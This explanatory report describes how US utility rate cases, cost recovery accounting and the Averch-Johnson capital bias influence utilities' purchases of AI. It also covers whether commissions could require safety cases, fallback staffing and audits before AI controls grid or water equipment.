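# Utility regulators and cost recovery rules as levers over AI adoption

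## How are utilities regulated, and where do they use AI?

Public utilities supply electricity, gas and water. One set of wires or mains can serve a street more cheaply than two competing sets, so most places have a single supplier, and customers cannot switch when prices rise or service gets worse. Governments deal with this by either owning the utility or regulating it. In the United States, the main regulator of investor-owned utilities is a state public utility or public service commission ("commission" for short). The utility gets an exclusive territory and in return must serve everyone there at prices the commission approves. In utility regulation, "cost recovery" means permission to collect a cost from customers.

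Utilities now use AI to forecast demand, inspect equipment and advise control room operators, and some vendors sell AI that adjusts pumps and valves by itself. Customers pay most of the cost of these systems, under cost recovery rules. Separate federal rules govern the reliability of the high-voltage grid. Both sets of rules are older than the current wave of AI, but they affect which systems utilities buy, and they might let a regulator demand evidence of safety before AI controls essential equipment.

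### The rate case

In May, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Arizona Public Service and Tucson Electric Power were seeking price increases of around 14%, which could raise bills for nearly 2 million people. To get these increases, each company has to go through a rate case, the proceeding in which a commission decides what a utility may charge. The details differ from state to state, but the steps follow much the same order.

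The utility first files an application for the revenue it wants, along with written testimony from several witnesses. According to S&P Global (2022), each witness supports one part of the request, such as depreciation or pension costs. The commission notifies the public, and outside parties such as industrial customers, consumer groups and cities apply to join the case as "intervenors." Some states also pay someone to argue for customers. In Florida, the legislature appoints a Public Counsel to do this, according to the Florida Public Service Commission. The Florida commission's own accountants, engineers and lawyers also review the figures and make a recommendation to the commissioners.

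In the next stage, discovery, the parties send the utility written questions, which it must answer. For an AI purchase, an outside party could ask for test results or the vendor's contract. Staff and intervenors then file testimony, the utility files a rebuttal, and lawyers cross-examine the witnesses. The Michigan Public Service Commission compares the process to a courtroom trial without a jury. An administrative law judge presides and writes a proposed decision, the parties file objections, and the commissioners issue the final order. The energy-policy academic Glosser (2026) notes in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* that a losing party can then go to court. The parties often settle instead.

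A rate case takes most of a year. In Georgia, the third and last set of hearings comes 160 to 165 days after filing, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *How Does the Commission Decide a Rate Case?* A typical case in Montana takes up to nine months, according to the Montana Public Service Commission's *How the PSC Sets Rates*, and the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission gives a range of 10 to 12 months. Michigan law limits a case to 10 months and lets a utility file at most once every 12 months, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Rate Case Issue Brief* (2018). An AI vendor could easily replace its model while a rate case involving that model is still pending.

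### The revenue requirement

Most of the argument in a rate case is about one number, the revenue requirement, which is the yearly sum that the utility may collect:

Revenue requirement = (rate base × allowed return) + depreciation + taxes + operating expenses

The rate base is the utility's investment in poles, pipes, power plants and some software that it has not yet written off. The allowed return is a percentage, set by the commission, that pays lenders and shareholders for the use of their money. Depreciation pays back the money itself, a portion each year. Operating expenses cover wages, fuel, repairs and subscriptions, and customers pay these with no profit added. Since only the rate base earns a return, a utility has some reason to prefer capital spending.

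A hypothetical electric company has a rate base of $1 billion and an allowed return of 7%, or $70 million. Its revenue requirement is that return plus $40 million of depreciation, $25 million of taxes and $165 million of operating expenses, for a total of $300 million. If the company sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the average price is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The commission then divides the $300 million among customer classes, the largest of which are generally residential, commercial and industrial, according to the Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Rate Cases*.

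Now suppose the operating expenses include $3 million for an AI forecasting service, and the commission refuses to let customers pay for it, which regulators call a disallowance. The revenue requirement falls to $297 million and the average price to 14.85 cents, a change few customers would notice. But $3 million is more than 4% of the company's return, and a larger share of its profit, because part of the return goes to lenders. If the company keeps the service, its shareholders pay for it. Disallowances often follow a prudence review, which tests whether the utility's decision was reasonable given what it knew or should have known at the time.

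### Who governs what

State commissions regulate the prices that households and businesses pay and the local networks that serve them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales, interstate transmission service, and interstate gas pipelines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes binding reliability standards, subject to FERC's approval, for the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage grid and the large generators connected to it.

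Publicly owned utilities mostly don't go through rate cases. A city council or a board sets their prices, and customer-owned cooperatives have their own elected boards. NERC's reliability standards still apply to both kinds of utility wherever they own or run part of the bulk power system. FERC does not regulate wholesale prices on Texas's main grid, which has few links to neighbouring grids, but NERC's standards apply there too.

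| Body | Local electric grid | High-voltage grid | Gas | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State commission | Prices and service of investor-owned utilities | Siting of lines; how their cost reaches retail bills | Local distribution companies; in most states, safety of in-state pipelines too | Investor-owned companies; in some states city systems too |
| FERC | Very little | Transmission service, wholesale prices, approval of reliability standards | Interstate pipelines | None |
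| NERC | Very little | Writes and enforces reliability standards | None | None |
| Board or council of a publicly owned utility | Its own network | Its own lines and plants, within NERC's standards | Its own network | Its own network |

The water sector has no counterpart to NERC, and most Americans get their water from publicly owned systems. Where a commission does have authority over water, rate cases follow the usual procedure. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Conventional Rate Case Overview* describes the steps for water utilities, from an application review and audit, through the revenue requirement and rate design, to a public hearing and a final decision. Other agencies handle drinking-water quality. For gas, the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration sets minimum pipeline safety standards, but in most states the commission inspects the lines that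 stay within the state and enforces the rules on them.

Companies that sell AI to utilities mostly fall outside all four rows of the table, unless they own or operate utility assets themselves, yet utilities buy much of their AI. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector. They expected the applications to come from outside suppliers, some of whom know utilities and others mainly AI. A regulator that wants something from such a supplier has to make the utility ask for it. This is harder for small utilities, which tend to buy where large ones can build and often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed. Small utilities also face lighter regulation, and Stewart and colleagues think they have adopted cloud computing,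 and probably AI, faster as a result.

AI companies do deal with the commissions as electricity customers. *The Hidden Regulators*, a report from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, draws on interviews with commissioners and staff across 12 states and describes five powers that commissions have over data centres: rulemaking, rate setting, permitting, planning and advising. All five are indirect, because the commission regulates the utility that supplies the data centre. For example, Idaho's House Bill 911, which Glosser discusses, requires a commission-approved contract for any new load above 50 megawatts, so that other customers do not pay for it. Who pays for the power that AI consumes is a separate subject from the use of AI to help run the utility, although the same commissioners may apply the same prudence test to both.

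### How much authority the AI has

Nobody has a full count of the AI that utilities use. In September 2026 New York's commission ordered its utilities to file a complete inventory, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* quotes the regulators as writing that the actual extent of AI in the utilities' operations "remains unclear". The examples below are therefore ones that utilities, vendors and reporters have chosen to publicise.

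Stewart and colleagues sort the uses by task: detection, prediction, control and optimisation, and business functions such as customer service. Sorting them by who acts on the output is more useful for a regulator. One of their examples is wildfire detection. A model that detects a line sparking in dry weather might alert a control room, where a person decides what to do, or it might shut down the line directly. The same model could be used either way. The first use is advisory AI, which forecasts or recommends while a person decides and acts. The second is closed-loop AI, whose output changes equipment settings without a person approving each action.

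Forecasting is the most established use of AI. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* (2025) observed that most AI tools in the energy sector had so far focused on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, describes two tools that predict how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The tools update their forecasts hourly, for two hours, a day and a week ahead. In September 2026 Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned electricity and water utility, announced that it was deploying a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. According to Google Cloud (2026), the model produces hundreds of possible weather scenarios, up to 15 days ahead, in under a minute.

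Santee Cooper's finance chief, Tami Wilson, told reporters that a one-degree temperature error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that buying the shortfall in an emergency can cost up to $100,000 an hour. That is $1,000 per megawatt-hour, an extreme price, so the "millions of dollars" the utility hopes to save each year will depend on how often such emergencies occur. People use the forecast to decide on fuel purchases and power plant commitments, but it doesn't control equipment directly. The utility also plans to let AI agents carry out some multi-step processes autonomously, but it declined to tell Utility Dive which ones or what the software cost.

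For inspection, a model usually sorts through images or sensor readings, and people decide which equipment to repair or which trees to cut. Con Edison, which serves New York City, said in September 2026 that it was using AI to strengthen inspection and mapping and to find equipment problems before they affected customers. The state-owned New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation near its lines. Mistakes are slow to show because no alarm sounds when the model misses a cracked insulator, for example, and a crew that trusts the model may not look at that pole again for years.

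The best-documented case of AI advising operators is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. Owners must ask CAISO before taking a power plant or line out of service, and its staff check how the outage would affect the rest of the system. CAISO receives more than 500 new generator requests and 200 transmission requests every day from the western region where it coordinates reliability. In 2025 it began a pilot of Genie, a set of AI agents from the software firm OATI. Latitude Media reported that operators were testing the agents one at a time that July, partly because of the risk of hallucination. By 2026 the system was in production. OATI executive Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, flags anomalies and cites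 its evidence, and that human reviewers make the final decision. These figures come from the vendor, and they measure Genie's speed but not how often it misses an outage that matters.

Operators' final say over an AI's recommendations means more if they sometimes reject them. From April 2022 to July 2024, a wastewater plant in Tucson, Arizona, ran a model to reduce the power used for aeration. Operators followed its recommendations 65% of the time, according to *Development and deployment of data-driven optimization models in full-scale wastewater treatment plants*, and power use still fell by an estimated 15% to 20%. The operators were evidently making their own decisions. Acceptance close to 100% would be harder to interpret, because the advice might be excellent or the staff might have stopped checking it.

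Closed-loop control is where the evidence runs thin. Automatic control is itself old in utilities, where protective relays have long cut off faulty lines faster than any person could. What is new is handing such decisions to a model that learned its behaviour from data. There is no confirmed case of closed-loop AI at a US electricity, gas or water utility dated 2025 or 2026. The nearest candidates each fall short in some way:

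- Stewart and colleagues present Entergy Louisiana as a successful example of closed-loop optimisation, crediting its system with preventing 536 outages by rerouting power automatically. But they also describe the system as predicting which transformers will fail so that the utility can replace them, and as dispatching field crews. That is advisory work, and their account does not settle which part of the system, if any, operates switches without approval.
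- The strongest dated candidate is Chinese. On 12 June 2026, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), an AI agent in Xinchang County responded to a surge of solar power by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing how five local lines were operating. Xinhua, the state news agency, does not say whether a dispatcher approved the commands.
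- RLCore, a start-up, launched a product in 2026 that can adjust chemical dosing, pumps and blowers at water plants by itself, with manual control always available. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* mentions a newly signed customer but does not name it, and the savings it quotes of 15% or 20% come from a simulation.

In an older American case that appears to be real autonomous control, Eastern Municipal Water District in California let an AI system control the air supply to a wastewater basin. Rockwell Automation's *EMWD Uses Technology to Meet Sustainability Goals*, a vendor's case study from October 2022, reports that the system used up to 31% less air and that staff did not need to intervene. The trial compared one month of ordinary control with one month of AI control, so other differences between the two months could explain some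 of the gain. Aeration is also a relatively safe place to start, because the tanks are large and respond slowly, which leaves people time to notice a mistake. They would have far less time with voltage on a power line. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes AI voltage control that researchers tested on real inverters and batteries connected to a simulated grid. Verdantix's *Market Insight* likewise finds that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control.

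State rate cases don't cover several of these examples. Santee Cooper, the New York Power Authority and Eastern Municipal answer to their own boards, and CAISO recovers its costs through charges that FERC approves. Public bodies may be overrepresented here because they publicise their projects more freely. But if a state commission used its control over prices to make AI safer, it would miss much of the known AI use.

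### Three demands a regulator might make

Before AI controls essential equipment, a regulator could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A safety case for AI that doses chlorine at one treatment plant would not automatically cover the same software at a plant with a different water source.

It could also require fallback capacity, meaning the staff, equipment and procedures needed to keep service running when the AI fails or someone switches it off. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence uses, such as autonomous protection of the grid, may need this, while customer energy reports need less. Besides a manual override button, the utility needs people on shift who can still run the plant by hand.

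The remaining demand is an audit, in which someone other than the system's operators examines the system and its records. Vendors often describe their products as auditable, as Khuhro does of Genie, but that only means that an outsider could check the records. Many utilities may not have systems that are auditable even in this sense. An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why.

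## How do cost recovery rules affect which AI a utility buys?

A utility can often either buy the software and servers to run a forecasting or inspection model itself, or pay a supplier a yearly subscription for the same model. Commissions have traditionally let utilities capitalise the purchase, recording it as an asset in the rate base, but treated the subscription as an operating expense. Since only the rate base earns a return, two systems that do the same job can be worth very different amounts to shareholders.

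### The Averch-Johnson result

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out the consequences of this kind of regulation in *Behavior of the Firm under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). They imagined a monopoly that chooses how much capital (K) and how much labour (L) to use. It pays a wage w and a cost of capital r, which is what lenders and shareholders require for the use of their money. If these inputs bring in revenue R, then:

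Profit = R − wL − rK

After paying for labour, the company may keep no more than an allowed return s on its capital:

R − wL ≤ sK

Suppose that s is higher than r, and that the company could earn more than the limit if nobody stopped it. It will then earn exactly the limit. Putting sK in place of R − wL in the first equation gives:

Profit = (s − r)K

The company can now raise its profit only by using more capital. To see how far it will go, maximise profit subject to the limit, using a Lagrange multiplier λ. This is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it keep one more dollar, and it lies between 0 and 1. The company still hires labour until the last worker brings in w, as an unregulated company would. But an unregulated company stops investing when the last dollar of capital brings in r, while the regulated one carries on until it brings in only:

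r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

This is less than r, so the company behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is. If r is 6%, s is 7% and λ is one half, the figure is 5%. The company will buy equipment that brings in five cents a year per dollar invested, even though each dollar costs six cents a year, because the equipment also raises the limit on the company's total earnings.

The preference for capital depends on the allowed rate of return, s, being higher than the cost of capital, r. If they are equal, the company earns nothing above its cost of capital however much it invests, so it has no reason to prefer capital. If s is lower, every extra dollar of investment loses money. The result also assumes that the regulator always holds earnings at the limit. In practice, prices stay fixed between rate cases, so a utility that cuts any cost keeps the saving for a while, which weakens the preference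 for capital.

Economists have tested the prediction since the 1970s, and the early results were mixed. Courville, in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (1974), found that American utilities used too much capital to generate power, while Boyes, in *An Empirical Examination of the Averch-Johnson Effect* (1976), found no such bias. These tests compare a plant's actual mix of inputs with an estimate of the cheapest mix, so a different estimate can change the result.

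Later work has used better comparisons. When the eastern United States limited nitrogen oxide pollution, some power plants were still under rate-of-return regulation and others sold into competitive markets. *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2010) found that the regulated plants were more likely to choose capital-intensive pollution controls. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Werner and Jarvis, 2022) found that commissions had cut allowed returns on equity by less than the cost of capital had fallen, and that utilities with higher allowed returns invested more. So allowed returns probably exceed the cost of capital at many American utilities today, although nobody can directly observe the return that shareholders require.

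### What the bias is worth

Suppose an AI system costs $20 million to buy and lasts ten years. The utility writes off $2 million a year and earns 7% on the balance at the start of each year. Those balances fall from $20 million to $2 million and add up to $110 million, so the return totals $7.7 million and customers pay $27.7 million. A supplier offers the same system for $2.2 million a year, or $22 million over the ten years. These figures ignore tax and discounting, and they assume that all other costs are the same for both options.

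If capital costs the utility 6%, buying the system earns its shareholders $1.1 million, because the utility collects a 7% return on the $110 million. The subscription earns them nothing. Customers pay $5.7 million more for the purchase than for the subscription, and only $1.1 million of that goes to shareholders. The other $4.6 million is waste, because the purchase is the more expensive option even after accounting for the utility's actual cost of capital. If capital cost the utility 7.5%, it would lose $550,000 by buying and would prefer the subscription.

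A gain of $1.1 million over ten years is $110,000 a year. The hypothetical electric company in the previous section earned a return of $70 million a year, so its managers could easily ignore the gain and choose whichever system worked better. The bias matters more for large systems. Marisa Uchin of the software company Oracle told the reporter St. John (2020) that replacing a big utility's customer information system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. On the terms above, a $200 million system would earn shareholders $11 million more than their capital cost. AI bought as part of a large customer or grid management system will be subject to this incentive, even if the AI is a small part of the price.

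Managers may also respond to the whole return, not just the part above the cost of capital. The consultant Jill Feblowitz told Utility Dive (2016) that a cloud supplier would have to halve a typical charge of $1 per customer per month to match what a utility gains by owning the system. In the example, the gain above the cost of capital is only 5% of the subscription price, but the full return of $7.7 million is 35%, much closer to Feblowitz's estimate. If managers think this way, they will prefer to own software even when the allowed return equals the cost of capital.

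The bias affects what utilities want AI to do as well as how they pay for it. The economist Alfred Kahn argued that companies under this kind of regulation will resist technologies that save capital. Suppose a model lets a utility run its existing lines closer to their limits and put off building a $100 million substation. Each year of delay costs shareholders about $1 million in returns above their cost of capital. A model that finds ageing transformers to replace adds to those returns, because the new transformers go into the rate base. A utility might therefore prefer the second model even if the first would save customers more.

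### How regulators have treated cloud software

The closest precedent for AI subscriptions is cloud software, which runs on the supplier's computers and is used over the internet. Brien Sheahan, then chair of the Illinois Commerce Commission, gave Utility Dive the example of Microsoft Office. A utility could put a purchased copy in its rate base, but a subscription to the cloud version, Office 365, was an operating expense.

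In November 2016 the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), to which the state commissions belong, passed a nonbinding resolution encouraging them to consider letting utilities earn a return on both kinds of software. NARUC's president, Travis Kavulla, told Utility Dive that under the existing treatment utilities might have a financial reason to choose the less efficient and less reliable option.

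Not every regulator agreed that there was a problem. In a personal presentation to NARUC the next summer, Danny Kermode, an official at Washington State's commission, argued that cloud fees already earn a return through working capital, the money investors put up to cover bills until customers pay. Kermode (2017) concluded in *Ratemaking and Cloud Computing* that capitalising the fees would make customers pay that return twice. The fees do earn a return, but it is small. If the utility in the example pays its $2.2 million a year about 45 days before customers repay it, the average balance is roughly $270,000. One percentage point of return on that balance comes to $27,000 over ten years, compared with $1.1 million if the utility buys. A commission could prevent the double payment by excluding capitalised fees from working capital.

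The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting standards that American companies follow. Under its 2015 standard, a company could capitalise cloud software only if the contract included a licence to take the software and run it elsewhere, and few contracts did. In August 2018 the FASB issued ASU 2018-15, under which companies capitalise the cost of implementing a cloud system, such as configuring it and connecting it to existing software. They still treat the subscription fee as an expense.

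FERC followed on 20 December 2019 with guidance on its own system of accounts, which most state commissions use. The FASB's standard treats implementation costs as prepaid expenses, which commissions usually leave out of the rate base, but FERC told utilities to record them as plant, which commissions usually include. This gave utilities an argument to use in state rate cases, but not a right to recover the costs. FERC (2023) has since created separate accounts for software, in a rule that took effect on 1 January 2025 and replaced the 2019 guidance. FERC again noted that it was not granting cost recovery in advance.

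It is unclear how much of the bias these changes removed. Danny Waggoner, of the trade group Advanced Energy Economy, told St. John that implementation costs are typically small compared with the cost of the software. His group represented cloud suppliers, who wanted utilities to earn a return on the whole contract.

Some commissions went further than the accounting standards. In May 2016 New York let utilities earn a return on prepaid subscriptions, although Utility Dive found some months later that no utility had yet asked to. In 2019 Alabama Power asked its commission to let it earn a return on software spending that included cloud services, and the commission agreed within the month. Wisconsin's commission let Madison Gas and Electric keep four cloud contracts worth $1.7 million in its rate base in 2020, partly to encourage the company to look for savings. Pennsylvania's commission allowed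 this treatment only for implementation costs at two of its utilities.

In December 2017, the Illinois commission told its staff to draft a general rule that would treat cloud and on-premises software equally. The draft let utilities count 80% of their cloud spending as capital. The commission approved the proposal unanimously in late 2019, but rejected the rule by three votes to two in 2020.

The majority objected that the rule lacked consumer protections, that its method of cost recovery was arbitrary and that the commission would have little oversight of the spending. They also pointed out that accounting rules already let utilities capitalise some costs, and that more and more utilities were moving to the cloud anyway. The two dissenters, Maria Bocanegra and Sadzi Martha Oliva, called these reasons "illogical, flawed and severely strained". They replied that the 80% figure came from methods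 the commission already used for software that utilities owned. They also argued that cloud systems were cheaper, quicker to install and less likely to become obsolete, and that utilities would need them to process data from renewable power and batteries.

The majority had a point about adoption. Oracle's surveys found that the share of utilities using some cloud software rose from 45% in 2016 to 71% in 2019, without any such rule. The dissenters could answer that utilities were moving their smaller systems and keeping the expensive ones. But even if they were right about the bias, capitalising subscriptions is a costly way to remove it. *New joint paper on the regulatory treatment of cloud computing services* (Winer, 2022) summarises four options for commissions that two trade groups, Advanced Energy Economy and the Edison Electric Institute, published in 2022. A utility could pay for the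 whole contract in advance and write it off like a purchase, pay year by year and write off each payment over the rest of the contract, or mix the two. Or it could keep the subscription as an operating expense and collect a small extra charge, called an adder, to make up for the return it gave up.

The table below applies these options to the earlier example, except the mixed option, which would fall in between. It assumes the supplier gives no discount for early payment, yearly payments are due at the start of each year, and the adder is 5%.

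| How the utility pays | Customers pay over ten years | Utility's gain above its cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the system | $27.7 million | $1.1 million |
| Subscribes, ordinary operating expense | $22.0 million | Nothing |
| Subscribes, pays it all in advance | $30.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Subscribes, writes off each payment over the rest of the contract | $27.0 million | $0.7 million |
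| Subscribes, operating expense plus adder | $23.1 million | $1.1 million |

The adder removes the utility's reason to buy at a cost of $1.1 million, while paying in advance costs customers an extra $8.5 million and makes the cheaper system the more expensive one. A supplier would normally discount a ten-year prepayment, which would narrow the gap, but the contract would also lock the utility into one AI model for a very long time. An adder set as a percentage of the bill rewards the utility for spending more, so a commission would do better to set it as a fixed sum.

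### What the rules mean for AI

An AI system has some costs that ordinary software does not. Someone has to train the model, retrain it when conditions change, and keep checking that its output is still good. The table shows how a utility would probably account for each cost.

| Cost | Likely treatment | Does it earn a return? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and a purchased licence | Capital | Yes |
| Setting up a subscribed model and connecting it to utility systems | Capital | Usually, if the commission agrees |
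| Subscription or usage fees | Operating expense | Usually not; Alabama is an exception |
| Training the utility's own model before use | Capital once testing has resolved the main uncertainties | From that point on |
| Retraining that adds a new function | Capital | Yes |
| Retraining that only restores accuracy | Operating expense | No |
| Monitoring, repeat testing and staff who check the output | Operating expense | No |

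The last two rows are inferences from the accounting treatment of ordinary software. Companies capitalise an upgrade only if it lets the software do something new, and retraining a demand forecasting model on last winter's data does not. FERC's newer accounts also treat software maintenance as an expense.

If these inferences are right, a utility earns a return on installing AI but not on monitoring it. This difference matters more for safety than whether the utility buys or subscribes. A utility could spend $20 million on a model and earn a return on it for ten years, while customers would repay reasonable monitoring costs with no profit added. The rules do not stop a utility from monitoring, but a manager choosing between a new system and better supervision of an old one would have a financial reason to choose the new system.

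Mississippi's commission has partly dealt with this for other software. In 2022 it let Mississippi Power spread many of the one-off costs of big technology projects, including staff training, data conversion and some upgrades, over later years. A commission could do something similar for testing an AI system before deployment. Monitoring is harder to fit into such an order because it is ongoing.

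A preference for owning AI might accidentally help utilities keep using the model they tested. An owned copy stays the same until the utility changes it, while a supplier might update a subscribed model overnight. Chris King of Siemens, which sells grid software, told Utility Dive that utilities often go years without upgrading software they own, while cloud customers always have the latest version. He meant this as an argument for the cloud, and an owned model may also keep its faults for years.

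In September 2025 the FASB changed the rules again with ASU 2025-06. Under the old rules, companies divided a software project into stages and started capitalising costs after the first. The new standard drops the stages, and a company may capitalise its costs once management has committed the money and the project will probably be completed and work as intended. A project does not meet the second condition if the software has novel or unproven functions and the company has not yet resolved the uncertainty "through coding and testing". The standard applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, and companies may adopt it early.

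Deloitte's *FASB Amends Guidance on the Accounting for and Disclosure of Software Costs* (2025) describes a company that decides in January to build an AI tool that reads customer contracts and writes an accounting analysis of them. The reading part uses existing technology, but nobody has built the writing part before. By the end of September, the company has done enough coding and testing to show that the writing part can work. It treats the cost of that part as an expense until then and capitalises it afterwards, including the training that gets the model ready, which finishes in December. In another example, a company buys a standard product from a reputable supplier along with a new analytical feature. It capitalises the standard product immediately, but not the work on the new feature.

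Utilities that follow these rules would have a stronger reason to buy established products. A utility that bought a standard forecasting tool could put the cost in its rate base from the start. If it helped to develop a new closed-loop controller, the early work would earn no return, which might slow down the riskiest uses of AI. But the accounting test depends on whether the software can be made to work, not on whether a failure would be dangerous. The test could even discourage careful development, because a utility can start to capitalise costs sooner if it declares the uncertainty resolved sooner. Commissions can depart from the standard. For example, they sometimes let utilities put storm repairs in the rate base, although an ordinary company could not treat those repairs as an asset.

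### Evidence from cloud software

Only one study has measured what happens when utilities can earn a return on cloud software. In *The Power of Accounting*, Brockbank, Ha and colleagues (2025) took 71 American utilities that each operated in a single state and searched 174 of their rate cases from 2013 to 2022 for the phrases "cloud computing" and "software as a service". The share of cases containing either phrase rose from about 46% before 2018 to about 69% from 2018 on. They took the increase as a sign that utilities were responding to the new accounting standards.

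They then divided the utilities into groups. They assumed that a utility could earn a return on cloud spending if a rate case decided between March 2018 and December 2020 contained either phrase, or if the commission had issued an order allowing the treatment. These 41 utilities were the "treated" group. The control group was the 15 utilities that never used the phrases and had no such order. They left out the remaining 15, which first used the phrases in 2021 or 2022. They compared how much each group changed after 2018, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out.

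The treated utilities reported $3 million of cloud spending in 2017 and $81.7 million in 2022, while the control group reported none in any year. Relative to the control group, the average outage at treated utilities became 46 to 55 minutes shorter, and NERC fined them less. There was no clear effect on how often outages happened, or on operating costs as a share of revenue.

The spending figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Brockbank and colleagues could see cloud spending only where utilities listed it among their regulatory assets, which are costs that a commission has agreed to let them collect later. A utility that treated its subscriptions as ordinary expenses would appear to spend nothing on cloud services. Some of the increase may therefore be existing spending that utilities reclassified as regulatory assets. The search terms used to find this spending were also broad, and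 included "data" and "system". Spending at treated utilities rose by about $800,000 to $900,000 a year, but the result is significant only at the 10% level in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that spending could not have fallen.

Outages got longer in both groups, but they grew less at the treated utilities. In the simplest version of the test, the increase was about 15 minutes in the treated group and 61 minutes in the control group. The treated utilities had started with outages about an hour longer, after allowing for size, finances and conditions in the state. They may have had more room for improvement, or they may have had an unusually bad few years before 2018 and then returned to normal. The same explanations may apply to the fines, which were also higher at the treated utilities to begin with. Most utilities paid no fine in most years, so a few large fines could have a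 big effect on the result.

The method of sorting utilities can also misclassify them. In a 2018 Illinois case, someone asked an Ameren witness whether the company's proposed rate base included any cloud projects that failed to meet accounting standards. That question alone would make the case count as a request for a return on cloud software. Brockbank and colleagues argue that such mistakes make an effect harder to find, which would be true if the mistakes were random. But utilities that discuss cloud software in their rate cases may also be modernising in other ways that shorten outages, such as installing automatic switches or trimming more trees.

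An earlier draft by Brockbank and colleagues suggests that something like this happened. Revenue per kilowatt-hour rose by 1.6 cents more at the treated utilities than in the control group. For a company selling 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, that is an extra $32 million. The treated utilities that reported any cloud spending in 2022 averaged about $2 million each. Cloud software cannot explain such a large increase, so the treated utilities must have differed from the others in some way that the method did not control for. The same difference could explain the shorter outages. The December 2025 version leaves out the test on prices.

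Both versions also exclude extreme values. Where they had a state average, Brockbank and colleagues dropped any observation more than three times that average. In the tests on fines and operating costs, they dropped the observations that most affected each result. This is a common precaution with small samples, but the control group had only 15 utilities, so the choice of what to drop could affect the results a good deal.

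The results also varied with who chaired each commission. Under Republican chairs, treated utilities increased their cloud spending more and their fines fell more. Outages also shortened more, but that difference was not statistically significant. Under chairs with more than three years' experience, spending rose more and fines fell, while under newer chairs fines rose. Experienced chairs may be better at telling good investments from bad ones. But these comparisons split an already small sample, and some rest on fewer than 70 observations, so they are better treated as ideas for further research.

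People in the industry think the accounting matters. Brockbank and colleagues surveyed 18 of them, and 12 of the 14 who answered the question agreed that a return on cloud spending would make their organisation more likely to invest in it. In a larger survey by the non-profit Cloud for Utilities, 58% of 152 utilities had chosen to own software because they could not earn a return on the cloud version. Utilities have a reason to say this because they would profit from a change in the rules, but their answers fit both the theory and the incentive in the worked example.

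None of this evidence is about AI. The most common use of the cloud in the smaller survey was dealing with customers, which has little to do with operating a grid. The case for a bias in AI purchases therefore rests on the theory, on the similarity between AI subscriptions and other cloud software, and on what utilities say about their own choices. This is enough reason to expect some effect on large purchases, but not enough to estimate its size.

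### Counting all spending together

Britain has tried to remove the distinction between capital and operating spending that causes this problem. Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity networks in Great Britain, began using a total-expenditure method, or "totex", in 2013, and the water regulator for England and Wales followed in 2015. The regulator sets a single allowance for most of a company's spending. It then adds a fixed share of the company's actual spending to the asset base, on which the company earns a return over many years. Customers pay for the rest in the same year. Spending on a subscription therefore adds as much to the asset base as spending the same amount on a server.

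Suppose a regulator applied this to the earlier example, with a fixed share of one half, and wrote off additions to the asset base over ten years. Buying the system would add $10 million to the asset base and earn the utility $550,000 above its cost of capital. Subscribing would add $11 million and earn it $605,000. The utility would no longer have a reason to buy the system. It would still earn slightly more from whichever option costs more in total, but British regulators also make companies bear part of any overspending and let them keep part of any saving. If the company's share were half, spending an extra $2 million would cost it $1 million, far more than the extra $55,000 of return.

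The method largely removes the bias toward buying over subscribing, but only if the share is fixed. Regulators usually set it close to the proportion of capital spending they expect. A company that believes buying more equipment now will persuade the regulator to raise the share next time still has a reason to prefer capital spending. The bias can also return where different kinds of spending have different shares, or where some costs fall outside the allowance. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, the company also still benefits from persuading the regulator to approve a bigger allowance.

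American commissions have generally not copied the method. Its main attraction for AI is that monitoring and retraining would count towards the asset base in the same way as the original purchase. But a company that keeps half of what it saves also profits from cutting its monitoring budget, and the regulator may not notice the cut until the model has made a serious mistake.

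## Can a commission make payment depend on safety evidence?

A utility that wants customers to pay for an AI system has to persuade the commission that the cost belongs in "just and reasonable" prices. That test allows the commission to ask whether the system is safe. But commissions usually decide on cost recovery after the utility has spent the money, and often after the system has started running.

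| Tool | When it acts | Who has to prove what | Could it require safety evidence before AI runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence review | Usually after the spending | The utility, that its decision was reasonable at the time | Only indirectly, if the utility expects the question |
| Used and useful test | Once the asset is in service | The utility, that the asset serves customers | Only if the commission makes a safety test part of being in service |
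| Advance approval with conditions | Before the spending | The utility, that the project is worth doing | Yes |
| Separate tracking account | During the project | The utility, that its costs fit the account's terms | Yes, if the terms say so |
| Disallowance | At the end of a case | The utility, that the cost was justified | No, though the threat may influence it |
| Outage penalty | After service fails | The commission, that the utility missed a target or managed badly | No |

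### How the tools work

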